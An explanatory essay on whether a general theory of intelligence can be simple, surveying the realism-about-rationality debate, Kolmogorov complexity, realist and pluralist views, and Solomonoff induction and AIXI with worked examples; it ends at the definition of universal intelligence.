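# Can a general theory of intelligence be simple if particular intelligent agents are complex?

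## The question and the concepts it needs

A general theory of intelligence would be a set of principles that hold for every intelligent system, whether animal, human or machine. People have long disagreed about whether such a theory exists and whether it could be short. In September 2018 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, coined the term "realism about rationality" for the view that reasoning has a simple mathematical account. *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the debate that followed, treats Ngo's question of whether intelligence is more like momentum or evolutionary fitness as central to the debate.

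Momentum is mass times velocity. The same equation applies to a planet and a billiard ball, and physicists can prove things about it. Fitness, roughly an organism's expected success in leaving descendants, is just as important to biology, but biologists can't write a short equation that derives an organism's fitness from its traits, because fitness depends on the whole body, the whole genome and the surroundings. For example, thick fur helps a fox in the Arctic but would be a burden in a desert. Ngo suspected at the time that intelligence resembles fitness. Counting descendants gives a definition of fitness, but it only specifies what to measure and doesn't explain how the result arises. Defining intelligence as an average score over many tasks would have the same limitation.

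Vanessa Kosoy replied to Ngo in the discussion of the 2018 essay. *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* introduces her as an independent researcher supported by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation known for mathematical work on AI safety. She argued that a simple theory of intelligence should exist even if every particular intelligent agent is complex, and compared intelligent agents to continents. We wouldn't expect a short equation for the coastline of Africa, because Africa is just one of the continents on all the planets there are, and its outline is largely an accident. But a fairly simple theory of planetary physics can tell us which shapes continents can take and which are more likely. In her view, a theory of intelligence would similarly describe the whole space of possible minds, in which a human brain is one rather arbitrary point.

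Kosoy named four things that make a particular mind complex:

- the hardware it runs on;
- the values it serves, which she described as a utility function or something more general;
- the class of environments it suits, which is narrower than the class of all possible ones;
- arbitrary flaws in its design, mild enough that the whole still behaves intelligently.

The debate began before it had a name, and its participants never fully agreed on what it was about. As the wiki page interprets it, some doubters thought that no mathematical theory of this kind exists. Others might accept that one exists but deny that it would help make real AI systems safe, because those systems are several layers of engineering removed from it. In a comment on Alex_Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025), an essay about mathematical research on agents, Ngo reported having since changed position "dramatically" and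 now endorsing something very close to the realism that the 2018 essay had questioned.

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists argued over a related question, whether human intelligence is one general ability or many separate ones. Legg and Hutter (2007) describe the debate in *Universal Intelligence*. Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and took this as evidence of a single general ability, *g*. Thurstone counted seven primary abilities, and Guilford ended up with 150 categories. The debate was only about human intelligence, which is one particular case, like a single coastline in Kosoy's comparison.

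### Agents, policies and environments

Legg and Hutter describe intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then give each part of the phrase an exact counterpart. An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. The environment is whatever lies on the other side of the exchange: it takes in each action and sends back an observation together with a reward, a number for how good the agent's situation is. Everything that has passed between them so far makes up the history. A policy is the rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, after any possible history:

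$$\pi(a_k \mid o_1 r_1 a_1 \dots o_k r_k)$$

Here $a_k$ is the agent's $k$-th action, and the $o$'s and $r$'s are observations and rewards. The environment is similarly a rule that maps histories to probabilities for the next observation and reward. In this framework an agent is just its policy, so two machines with different internals count as the same agent if they would act alike in every situation.

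Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses whether zero, one or two heads will come up. A correct guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time. The best policy is therefore to always guess one, which can be written in a single line and earns 50 cents a round on average.

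Suppose instead that both coins land heads with the same probability $p$, which may differ from one half. Two heads then come up with probability $p^2$ and one head with probability $2p(1-p)$, so two is the better guess when $p$ is above two thirds. At $p = 0.9$, guessing one wins about 18 rounds in a hundred and guessing two wins about 81. A player who does not know $p$ should keep a tally of heads and base each guess on it. This policy takes more lines to write down. Whether the extra lines improve the results depends on the environment class, the set of possible worlds in which the agent should do well. If the class contains only fair coins, the tally does not help.

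Goals are specified separately, by a utility function that assigns a number to each possible outcome or history, with higher numbers for what the agent or its designer values more. In the coin game, the natural choice is the money won. A parent who wants to lose to a child has the opposite utility function and therefore a different best policy, even with the same fair coins. That policy is to guess two every time, which loses three rounds in four on average.

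A complex environment does not always require a complex policy. Legg and Hutter imagine an environment where actions and observations are related in intricate ways, but the reward is at its maximum whatever the agent does. Every policy is optimal there, including one that does nothing. On their account, a problem is hard when its simplest good solution is complex, which is different from its environment being complex.

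The player with the tally needs one more thing, a starting opinion. If the first three rounds all give two heads, are the coins biased, or was it luck? That depends on how likely a bias seemed before the first toss. A prior is a set of weights of this sort, one for each possible environment, which the agent holds before it has observed anything. Data cannot do the whole job alone, because many hypotheses fit any finite run of observations. Take the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The formula $2k$ fits it and predicts 10. Legg and Hutter point out that

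$$2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$$

fits it too, and predicts 58. People who answer 10 are using Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits. Turning the razor into mathematics requires a measure of simplicity, and the same measure gives a meaning to the question whether a theory, or a mind, is simple.

### Counting complexity in bits

The usual measure of complexity is the length of a computer program, where the computer is a simple one called a Turing machine. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, describes this machine as an endless tape of cells, a head that scans one cell at a time, and a finite list of rules. Each cell holds a 0, a 1 or a blank. Each rule applies to one combination of the machine's internal state and the symbol under the head. The rule tells the machine to write a symbol or move one cell left or right, and which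 state to enter next. The machine halts when no rule applies.

We can write a Turing machine's list of rules in 0s and 1s. This makes possible a universal Turing machine, which reads the code for any other machine along with an input and simulates that machine on that input. Python, C and Lisp can compute exactly the same functions as Turing machines, so using a tape doesn't change which functions can be computed.

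The description length of an object $x$, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal machine $U$ produce it:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\, l(p) : U(p) = x \,\}$$

where $l(p)$ is the length of program $p$. Consider a string of a million alternating bits, 010101 and so on. A short program produces it: print "01" 500,000 times. The number 500,000 takes 19 bits, and the instruction to repeat and print takes a fixed number more. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) uses alternating bits as its classic example, because the description grows only with the logarithm of the number of repetitions. Doubling the string costs about one extra bit.

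If you toss a fair coin a million times and write down the results, almost certainly no program that produces the list is much shorter than one that contains all of it, because there are too few short programs. There are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ strings of a million bits and fewer than $2^{999{,}980}$ programs with under 999,980 bits, so fewer than one string in a million has a program that saves more than 20 bits. *A Short Introduction to Kolmogorov Complexity* (2010) states the general result that a randomly picked string has an exponentially small chance of having a much shorter description. *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020) explains Kolmogorov's definition of randomness, in which a random sequence is one that has no description noticeably shorter than itself.

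Like the coastline comparison, the coin tosses show that a class can have a short description even when individual members of it are incompressible. This particular list of a million results has no short description, but the process that produced it can be described briefly as independent tosses with equal chances of heads and tails.

$K$ depends on the choice of reference machine, but only up to a constant. For any two universal machines $U$ and $V$ there is a number $c$, the same for every $x$, such that

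$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c$$

The proof uses a common programming technique. Someone with a Python program and a computer that runs only Lisp can write a Python interpreter in Lisp and put it in front of the program. The interpreter adds the same number of bits, $c$, whatever the program does. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov's expectation that complexities measured on reasonable machines would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, but the 2012 paper on two-dimensional complexity warns that $c$ can be arbitrarily large in practice.

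A difference of a few hundred bits between machines hardly matters for the million-bit strings, but it could be larger than a theory that is only a few hundred bits long. The claim that a page of mathematics covers minds that would take billions of bits to write out therefore holds for any reasonable choice of machine. Whether one such page is simpler than another may depend on which machine we choose.

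No algorithm can compute $K$, and according to *Fundamentals of Computing*, none can compute even a lower bound on it that rises above a constant. Finding a short program for an object proves that the object is simple, but failing to find one proves little. Something similar probably holds for theories of intelligence. An optimist could win the argument by writing down a good, simple theory, but a sceptic has no comparable way to show that none exists.

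$K$ also does not depend on running time. A three-line program counts as short even if it takes trillions of years to finish.

### Theory, algorithm and finished agent

Because of running time, it helps to distinguish three things someone might be describing when they call intelligence simple. The first is the theory, meaning the principles that determine what counts as doing well for an agent and how its performance depends on its resources and circumstances. The second is the best practical algorithm, a program that would do well across many environments and that a real machine could run in reasonable time. The third is a particular finished agent, with everything it has learned and every quirk of its construction.

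Simplicity in one of these does not guarantee simplicity in the next. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, weights all computable environments by simplicity and maximises expected reward. Its definition is short, but no computer can run it. A short practical algorithm can also grow into a long agent. A coin-game player might start as ten lines of code, but if it stores the result of every toss, then after half a million rounds it holds a million bits that its programmer did not write.

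Combining the possible answers gives three pictures of intelligence. On the *simple-algorithm picture*, the theory is short, and so is some practical, highly capable algorithm. A programmer with the right idea could write the algorithm in a few pages, and most of the finished agent's length would come from what it learned afterwards.

In the *simple-theory, complex-agents picture*, the theory is short, but the programs anyone can run need not be. Capable agents are long because of Kosoy's four sources, or because good algorithms are themselves long. Kosoy's own answer fits this picture. She left open whether intelligence has a fairly simple efficient algorithm or only a series of better and better ones that grow without limit, and she expected a theory in either case.

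On the *no-simple-theory picture*, no short theory explains much about intelligence, because the word covers many different abilities or mechanisms. People who hold this view can accept AIXI as mathematics, but they object that its definition leaves nearly everything about real minds unexplained.

All three pictures allow finished agents to be complex. The complexity of the human brain is therefore not evidence for any one of them over the others until we know where that complexity comes from.

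Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, find a similar, mostly unspoken division among AI researchers. Realists believe that all intelligence comes from one universal process, which science can discover and use as a standard for ranking systems. Pluralists believe that there are many processes with no common measure, and that each can be understood only in the setting that formed it. When both look at the same curve of AI performance against model size, a realist may see progress towards general intelligence, while a pluralist may see better scores on particular tests. Oldenburg and colleagues also describe an intermediate position, held by people who accept the diversity but still look for common principles.

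That middle position only loosely matches the picture of a simple theory with complex agents. Their realism already allows brains and neural networks to approximate the same optimum in different ways, which is much of what Kosoy said. The clearer difference is over ranking. A short theory of intelligence could cover a crow, a person and a chess program without ranking them, just as planetary physics does not rank coastlines.

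## Reasons to expect a simple theory, and reasons to doubt it

Kosoy's comparison with coastlines is part of an argument about when Occam's razor applies. In her view, how simple a theory can be depends on how much information it takes to specify its subject. A theory of planets has to single out planets from everything else atoms can form, and a description of the Earth has to single out one planet among all of them. She compares this to zooming in. The theory has to include the information about where to zoom, which makes it longer.

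Her argument for a simple theory of intelligence has two premises:

1. We should expect a theory to be simple unless it takes a lot of information to specify its subject.
2. It takes little information to specify the space of all possible minds, because we don't have to pick out a planet, a species or a machine.

She concludes that a theory of all possible minds should be simple. To support the second premise, she argues that rationality is in a sense more fundamental than physics, because we need rules for forming correct beliefs before we can find the correct physics. She told her interviewer, Will Petillo, that by "agent" she means any system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of its world and uses them to make long-term plans, a definition that includes humans and possible aliens.

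Kosoy expects some parts of the theory to be cleaner than others. She pictures a tower with the general theory on the ground floor. Broad limits on computation also belong there, such as whether a program's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, because the answer is the same on any ordinary computer. Exact running times depend on the machine, so they belong on a higher, messier floor. Goals and physical surroundings add further floors.

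The first premise is the weak point, because a subject can have a short specification and no complete theory. One sentence is enough to specify the computer programs that eventually halt, but Turing proved that no program can correctly sort all programs into those that halt and those that run forever. Kosoy could answer that computer scientists still have a short and useful theory of computation, which includes Turing's proof. Her own model for a theory of intelligence is complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Proving that a problem takes exponential time doesn't reveal the best way to solve it, but it does show that only small or special cases can be solved in practice. Kosoy expects a theory of intelligence to classify agents in a similar way. It would not predict exactly what an agent will do, because any program that could do this would in effect be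 another copy of the agent.

Ngo thought that Kosoy had restated the disagreement more than argued for her side. Intelligence does not have to be simple just because it is useful for discovering physics. Ngo pointed out that mathematics lets us analyse tic-tac-toe but is much more complex than tic-tac-toe.

This is logically correct, but the example is less clear than it looks. The nine squares can fill up in at most 362,880 orders, and a short program using very little mathematics can go through them all and find that neither player can force a win. Mathematics as a whole is enormous, but the axioms that most mathematicians use fit on a page. Kosoy is right to expect a short theory if intelligence is like the axioms, but not if it is like the full body of theorems.

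In a later discussion, one commenter suggested that the two sides meant different things by "fundamental". Reasoning is fundamental in the sense that we need it to discover physics, and physics is fundamental in the sense that reasoners are made of matter. Another commenter answered that neither sense implies that rationality has a simple core. That seems right, so Kosoy's argument depends on the small amount of information in her second premise.

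Ngo also pointed out that most human reasoning is nothing like a proof. People link vague concepts and notice useful patterns, and nobody knows how to formalise this. Kosoy replied that a system can follow a mathematical rule without containing a description of it, as a pocket calculator does when it multiplies. Ngo agreed, but still counted the failure to formalise intuition as some evidence that it can't be done. The strength of that evidence depends on how long and how well people have tried.

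### Handaxes and nuclear reactors

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, both of MIRI, argue that evolution found some underlying pattern that works again and again. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that the genes that let our ancestors chip handaxes also let them make spears and bows, and that more or less the same genes produced brains that invented agriculture and nuclear reactors. Bees, whose brains are specialised for hives, can't build dams. If every task needed its own principle, humans would have had to evolve a brain area for reactors before they could build them, which they did not do.

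One argument for expecting a simple theory compares intelligence to fire. Someone in the ancient world who saw many fires burn in similar ways had reason to suspect a common cause, even without knowing any chemistry. There is no similar reason to look for a simple theory of last week's winning lottery numbers, because they were drawn once and there is nothing more to understand about them.

The argument works well against the idea that each task has its own principle, but less well against the idea that the brain combines many separate tricks. Suppose the brain has 500 tricks, such as counting, imitating others and planning backwards from a goal, and designing a reactor uses 200 of them. This brain needs no area dedicated to reactors, but a full account of it would still have to describe all 500 tricks. Reactor engineers also learned from thousands of years of other people's discoveries,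 so part of their flexibility comes from human culture rather than from any one brain.

Ngo had raised a related objection in the 2018 essay, accepting that human flexibility supports the idea of a simple theory but noting that an animal can also be fit in an environment its ancestors never lived in. European rabbits did very well in Australia, but their success did not give biologists a short formula for a rabbit's fitness.

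Soares and Yudkowsky also argue from history that claims that a phenomenon is beyond understanding have generally proved wrong. Scientists and philosophers once widely believed in vitalism, the mistaken view that physics and chemistry could never account for life. As late as 1903 the physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that biologists were again accepting "something beyond mere gravitational, chemical, and physical forces". Soares and Yudkowsky add that such claims are less modest than they sound, because anyone who makes one about intelligence is predicting that scientists a million years from now will know little more about it than we do.

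The history of vitalism is a good reason to think that people can understand intelligence, but a much weaker reason to think that the explanation will be short. Life turned out to be chemistry, but the chemistry of a single cell fills thick textbooks. A sceptic about simple theories can accept all of that history and predict that intelligence will also be understandable but take a long explanation.

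The choice of historical examples matters too. A commenter called Villiam imagined two groups of early astronomers. One insists that planets must follow a simple rule and tries circles. The other expects only approximations and exceptions. The first group is wrong about circles, but its successors are the ones who work out the orbits, because the second group has no reason to keep looking. Ngo replied that sociologists studying happiness or investors studying why start-ups succeed can make progress by experiment, while someone who looks for elegant equations in those fields may waste years on unjustified simplifications. A comment under Alex_Altair's essay reported that Ngo later moved away from this contrast, and it also recommended treating sociology and ethics much more like physics.

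Soares and Yudkowsky's main reason to expect a simple theory is that people already understand part of intelligence. One example is what makes an explanation good. "My neighbour is a witch; she did it" sounds simpler than Maxwell's equations and seems to explain everything. Probability theory shows why fitting every result equally well is a fault. Suppose an experiment has ten possible results and a witch could equally well have caused any of them. The witch hypothesis then gives each result a probability of one tenth. If a physical theory gave the result that occurred a probability of nine tenths, the evidence favours the physical theory by a likelihood ratio of nine to one. The calculation is the same for electricity, medicine or a murder trial.

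Their other example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Programmers wrote its code by hand, so they could inspect any piece and see what it contributed. Deep Blue shows that people can fully understand a machine that outplays them, but it could only play chess. The likelihood ratio is much more general, but it only compares hypotheses that someone has already thought of.

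Soares and Yudkowsky accept that some intelligent systems may have no short explanation, which puts their position close to Kosoy's. A language model such as ChatGPT may produce the same behaviour through machinery in a thousand different places, and could remain hard to understand after decades of study. Similarly, we know what fire is, even though no two logs burn in exactly the same way and we may never be able to predict which ember will float off first.

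### Whether perfect rationality makes sense

By 2020 Ngo thought that the original essay had conflated two questions. One is how lawlike the best description of the way intelligence works will be. The other is whether intelligence is still well defined in the limit, as an agent becomes arbitrarily intelligent. Ngo kept the phrase "realism about rationality" for the second question. Calling someone rational suggests a perfect standard that the person approaches, but calling one person more intelligent than another does not.

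One organism can be fitter than another, but it is unclear what a perfectly fit organism would be. We might imagine one that lives forever and has infinitely many offspring, but biologists would learn little from studying it, because real fitness consists of trade-offs in particular surroundings. The ideas behind the theory of evolution came largely from observing actual plants and animals. Ngo suspected that the concept of perfect rationality breaks down in the same way, and that researchers who study ideal agents are therefore starting in the wrong place.

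Studying extreme cases has sometimes helped scientists. Ngo mentioned Einstein's thought experiments about very high speeds, and Malthus, whose work on long-run population growth influenced Darwin. Whether an extreme case is useful seems to depend on whether the concept being studied still makes sense there. Speed does, but Ngo doubted whether intelligence does.

Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, was also sceptical of a perfect limit, but thought Ngo had misread the research. One of MIRI's main results is logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. An ideal reasoner would already know every consequence of the axioms, so it would not need this method. Logical induction is for reasoners with limited time, and it describes how their opinions should improve as they compute more. It still needs a huge amount of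 computing power. Demski said this was because the researchers had inherited perfect rationality from older theories and were trying to make it more realistic.

Ngo doubted that this could work if the starting point makes no sense. Demski answered that the starting point was already useful before anyone fixed it. People who gamble or do statistics often make better decisions by multiplying probabilities by payoffs and adding up the results, although none of them is an ideal agent. So an idealisation can be useful even if nothing in the world could match it. But usefulness in gambling and statistics doesn't show that the same idealisation will describe a machine far more intelligent than we are, which was Ngo's worry.

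### Birds, cars and ciphers

Even if a short theory exists, it might be of little use to a safety engineer, or to anyone else who wants to build a mind or predict what one will do. Ngo compared it to an abstract theory of evolution, which can show that species evolve faster when predators are around, or that sexual reproduction helps a species adapt to new environments. Such conclusions don't help anyone build a better bird. Ngo expected a theory of intelligence to yield similar ones, for example that agents achieve less when other agents oppose them, or that agents with more computing power do better in new environments.

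Kosoy strongly disagreed. She thought birds were a confusing example, because improving a bird means modifying a messy system that already exists. Making something like a bird from scratch would require a theory of machines that maintain and copy themselves. She preferred to compare AI to cars. Engineers who designed cars purely by trial and error might miss explosions too rare to show up in a feasible number of tests. With chemistry and thermodynamics, they can rule out dangerous designs before building them.

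Her other comparison was with cryptography. People used ciphers for thousands of years with almost no theory. Even in the 1960s, when Claude Shannon had already published his mathematics of secrecy, a sceptic might have said that the subject was too messy for theory to help in designing real ciphers. Shannon's work ignored limits on an attacker's computing power. Cryptographers now account for these limits, and prove that anyone who can break a given system can also solve a particular mathematical problem. They usually can't prove that the problem itself is hard, so the security of many systems depends on a few shared conjectures. If a conjecture turns out to be false, cryptographers know which systems to replace. Kosoy hopes for guarantees of the same kind about AI.

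People design cars and ciphers part by part, and can choose parts that the theory covers. AI companies instead set up a training process and get a network whose inner workings nobody specified, which is closer to breeding birds. Kosoy acknowledged to Petillo that there is no good theory of why deep learning, the training of many-layered networks, works as well as it does. She hopes that someone will find one and that it will fit into her own theory. She pointed out in 2018 that people built engines before they had thermodynamics, so success by trial and error does not show that no theory is possible.

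### Precision and layers of theory

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, proposed a more exact test of whether a theory would be useful, which is whether it is precise enough for people to build further layers of theory on top of it. Large software projects depend on such layers. A Python programmer can write "x + y" and get the sum without thinking about how the machine stores numbers. In C, numbers that grow too large can overflow and give a wrong answer, so the programmer has to keep the lower layer in mind. Shah called this kind of abstraction leaky. Engineers can build a search engine on top of logic gates because the gates hardly leak at all, and nobody could explain the search engine in terms of gates alone.

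The wiki page *Something like realism about rationality* reconstructs Shah's case from three premises:

- It is very hard to use an imprecise theory to build things two or more levels above it.
- Real systems with general intelligence are two or more levels above the mathematical theories that MIRI studies.
- Those theories will always be imprecise in this sense.

If all three hold, even true theories won't help anyone build safe AI. Shah held this view with low confidence, and allowed that an imprecise theory can still be useful one level above it.

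The number of layers in a theory matters because errors compound. If each layer holds in 90% of cases and the failures are independent, five layers all hold in about 59% of cases. If each layer holds in 99.9% of cases, all five hold in more than 99%. Daniel Filan, a former MIRI intern, accepted this reasoning but noted that engineers can plan for failures. A computer keeps working when some of its transistors fail because its designers allowed for this. Similarly, a theory with reliable margins of error could support several layers. Shah doubted that anyone would find margins narrow enough to be useful, since most existing bounds of this kind for deep learning are too loose.

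Filan also gave examples of imprecise theories that people have successfully built on. Management advice has raised the productivity of companies in developing countries, and the founders of the United States designed its government after long arguments about liberty. Shah counted these as structures one level above their theories.

Demski agreed that Shah had found a real point of disagreement between them. But in a review of Ngo's essay, Demski placed rationality closer to fitness in biology than to momentum in physics, and argued that this was no reason to give up on a theory of it. Even without a formula for fitness, biologists are much better off with the theory of evolution, which explains why so many different animals share features. Demski would be glad to have a similar theory for agents.

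Fitness can even appear in exact equations, as Filan pointed out by mentioning one that George Price published in 1970:

$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \operatorname{Cov}(w, z) + \operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

Here $z$ measures some trait of each parent and $w$ is the parent's number of surviving offspring. The bars stand for averages over all parents. $\Delta\bar{z}$ is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next, and $\Delta z$ is the average difference in the trait between a parent and its offspring. The covariance $\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)$ is positive if animals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring.

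Suppose that half the foxes in an Arctic valley have thick fur ($z=1$) and leave three surviving cubs each, while the other half have thin fur ($z=0$) and leave one each. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each fox has one parent and the same type of fur as that parent, so the last term is zero. The average number of cubs is 2, and the covariance is $1.5 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. The share of foxes with thick fur therefore rises by $0.5/2 = 0.25$, from half to three quarters. The equation holds exactly for any species and any trait, but it doesn't explain why foxes with thick fur leave two more surviving cubs, which someone would have to learn by studying the foxes and the valley.

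Demski also argued that biologists have built on the concept of fitness. The theory of kin selection explains why animals help their relatives. In its simplest form, a gene for helping spreads if $rb > c$, where $r$ measures how closely the two animals are related, $b$ is the number of offspring the relative gains, and $c$ is the number the helper gives up. For full siblings, $r$ is one half, so the sibling must gain more than two offspring for each one the helper gives up.

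Shah accepted such equations as long as people can estimate the inputs, but asked what anyone had made with them. Farmers were breeding animals long before Darwin. Ben Pace, another participant, was willing to bet that the theory of natural selection had revolutionised medicine, and several people mentioned the advice not to overuse antibiotics because overuse lets resistant bacteria spread. Shah found this example somewhat convincing, though doctors might have learned the same lesson from experience, with more deaths along the way. If so, a rough theory is most useful when mistakes must be avoided. Demski thinks this may be true of advanced AI, because people might build very capable systems without understanding them but could hardly be confident that those systems were safe.

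The wiki page adds that even an exact theory of how to build agents may reveal little about an AI system that was not built according to it.

### One intelligence or many

Most people in the 2018 exchange assumed that "intelligence" names one subject, and argued about how simple or useful a theory of it would be. The pluralists whom Oldenburg and colleagues describe reject this assumption. They grant that mathematics can describe a particular ability, such as the way a desert ant finds its nest, but deny that one framework could unify all these descriptions. In their view, an ability consists partly of the body and surroundings it belongs to, so leaving those out to find a general principle leaves out part of the ability itself.

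Pluralists cite the octopus as one example. Much of its neural processing takes place in its arms, which act partly on their own, so pluralists ask where the general algorithm would be. Realists can reply that a single computation may be spread over many places, as it often is in a data centre. Pluralists answer that this assumes the computation can be separated from the body, which they dispute.

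Realists and pluralists have a similar dispute about problems. A realist may say that animals with very different senses all solve the problem of planning a route. Pluralists reply that the shared problem exists only in the mind of the scientist who compares them. But a theory can be good even if a scientist invented the category it uses. A ship's officer and a robot vacuum cleaner have nothing obvious in common, but if both estimate their position only from speed and direction, we can correctly predict that both will build up errors as they travel. A common description is useful if it predicts something about a system that we did not already know from studying that system alone.

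Pluralism also has a problem, which Oldenburg and colleagues describe. If there is no universal standard, and we can judge a way of thinking only by how well it works in its own setting, then every species that has survived counts as intelligent. The word would apply to slime moulds, elephants and people alike, so it would no longer distinguish anything. We also couldn't compare animals, because we would have to judge each one in its own body and environment, and no other animal shares both.

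Pluralists can accept this and stop using the word. Oldenburg and colleagues suggest that pluralists would instead ask about other properties, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents or how efficiently it uses its resources. This position is consistent, and losing a familiar word is not evidence against it. But these properties also require comparisons. To say that one machine is more dangerous than another, we need some account of what each can achieve and against whom, which is part of what a general theory was supposed to provide.

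Realists also face a difficulty, because those described by Oldenburg and colleagues accept that different systems may be optimal under different limits on time, memory or energy. If the best design changes whenever these limits change, the universal standard may rank very few real systems. That would leave a rule that connects resources and circumstances to good designs, which is the kind of theory Kosoy wants.

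A researcher may believe that all intelligence comes from one process and still test each ability separately, because no one has a good universal measure. So you can't tell from someone's preference for separate tests whether they expect a simple theory.

### What each picture predicts

Arguments from Occam's razor and the history of science have not settled the question, but the three pictures also lead to different predictions about what we can observe. The predictions below are tendencies, so a single result could fit more than one column, especially because the middle picture allows many sources of complexity.

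| | Simple-algorithm picture | Simple-theory, complex-agents picture | No-simple-theory picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Algorithms** | A few pages of code are enough for a practical and highly capable learner. | Better algorithms may keep getting longer, but general laws relate their length and running time to what they can do. | Different abilities need different algorithms, and no general law relates them. |
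| **AI progress** | A few general methods, with more data and computing power, improve performance on almost everything. | General methods help widely, but engineers also need many details that suit the machine, the goal and the task. | Progress on one kind of task carries over poorly to others, and each needs its own methods. |
| **Brains** | One learning procedure does most of the work across the brain, with little else built in. | Brains have a lot built in, and most of it traces back to their hardware, values, environment or flaws. | Brains are collections of special mechanisms, each with its own explanation. |
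| **Similarity between systems** | Capable systems arrive at much the same methods, even if they started out very differently. | Systems are alike where they face the same limits, goals and environments, and differ in predictable ways elsewhere. | Similarities are patchy and come mostly from shared ancestry or shared training data. |

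## The shortest candidate theory: Solomonoff induction and AIXI

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is the best-known attempt to write down a complete theory of intelligence. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) defines AIXI in one line and mentions introductions to it that run to 2, 12, 60 and 300 pages. The definition combines Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which provides beliefs about an unknown world, with decision theory, which provides a way to choose actions given those beliefs.

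### Predicting the next bit

Solomonoff wanted to predict the next symbol of a sequence without knowing what produces it. Imagine feeding a universal Turing machine $U$ with fair coin tosses in place of a program that somebody wrote. The probability that its output starts with the string $x$ is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-l(p)}$$

The sum covers every program $p$ whose output starts with $x$, and the star stands for whatever comes afterwards. The weight $2^{-l(p)}$ is the chance of getting exactly the bits of $p$ by tossing a fair coin, so each extra bit of length halves it. This makes $M$ an exact version of Occam's razor. $M$ also keeps every hypothesis that fits the data, however complicated, a principle that Hutter credits to Epicurus.

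The probability that bit $b$ follows the string $x$ is $M(xb)/M(x)$. This is Bayesian updating. Programs that would have printed something else drop out, and the others keep their relative weights.

Suppose there were only four programs, with these invented lengths:

| Program | Length in bits | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 0 forever | 3 | 16/128 | 000000… |
| Repeat 01 | 4 | 8/128 | 010101… |
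| Repeat 0110 | 6 | 2/128 | 011001… |
| Print 0101, then 1 forever | 7 | 1/128 | 010111… |

The first bit is 0, which all four programs print, so their relative weights don't change. The program that prints only zeros has 16/27 of the weight, so the second bit should be 0 with probability 59%. It is 1, which eliminates that program. The third bit should be 0 with probability 9/11, or 82%. It is 0, which eliminates "repeat 0110". Both remaining programs correctly predict that the fourth bit is 1. After 0101, their weights are in the ratio 8 to 1, so the fifth bit should be 0 with probability 8/9, or 89%.

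If a predictor always predicts the bit with more weight behind it, each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The weights of all programs add up to at most one, and the program that produces the sequence always keeps its weight of $2^{-l}$, where $l$ is its length in bits. The predictor can therefore make at most $l$ mistakes. In the example, if the seven-bit program is the true one, the predictor makes two mistakes, at the second and fifth bits.

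The full theory uses infinitely many programs and also covers random sources such as biased coins. Solomonoff proved that its predictions quickly approach the true probabilities whenever a computable process generates the data. This is perhaps the best evidence for a short theory of intelligence, because a one-line definition comes with a guarantee for every computable source, although the guarantee covers only prediction.

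### Choosing an action

AIXI applies the same weights to environments that respond to what the agent does. Suppose its life lasts $m$ cycles. Let $a$ be the full list of its actions and $e$ the full list of what it receives in return, where each entry $e_i$ is an observation together with a reward $r_i$. The weight of this history is

$$w(a, e) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a)\,=\,e} 2^{-l(q)}$$

Each $q$ is a program that could be the environment, and the sum covers every program that would answer the actions $a$ with exactly $e$. In cycle $k$, AIXI takes the action

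$$\arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} w(a, e)\,(r_k + \dots + r_m)$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last brackets contain the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life, which AIXI multiplies by the weight of the history that leads to it. The sums average over what the environment might do next, and the maxima pick the best reply, alternating up to the last cycle. The "arg max" selects the action with the highest expected total.

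The most likely prediction doesn't always lead to the best action. Suppose an agent has seen 0101 and has to bet on the fifth bit, which is eight times as likely to be 0 as 1. A correct bet on 0 earns a reward of 1, and a correct bet on 1 earns a reward of 10. The expected rewards are 8/9 and 10/9, so AIXI bets on 1.

Legg and Hutter show in *Universal Intelligence* why an agent must also look ahead. In their example, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and slide down in the next cycle for a much larger one. Resting in the first two cycles earns 1/32 and then 1/64, about 0.05 in total. Climbing and then sliding earns 0 and then 1/4. An agent that maximises only its next reward will stay at the bottom. AIXI's formula includes all later rewards, so an AIXI that knows about the slide will climb it.

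The formula contains nothing about language, vision, memory or curiosity. Hutter expects such abilities to emerge from maximising reward in worlds where they help.

### One number for any agent

Legg and Hutter used the same weights to define a score for any agent whatever, which they call universal intelligence:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

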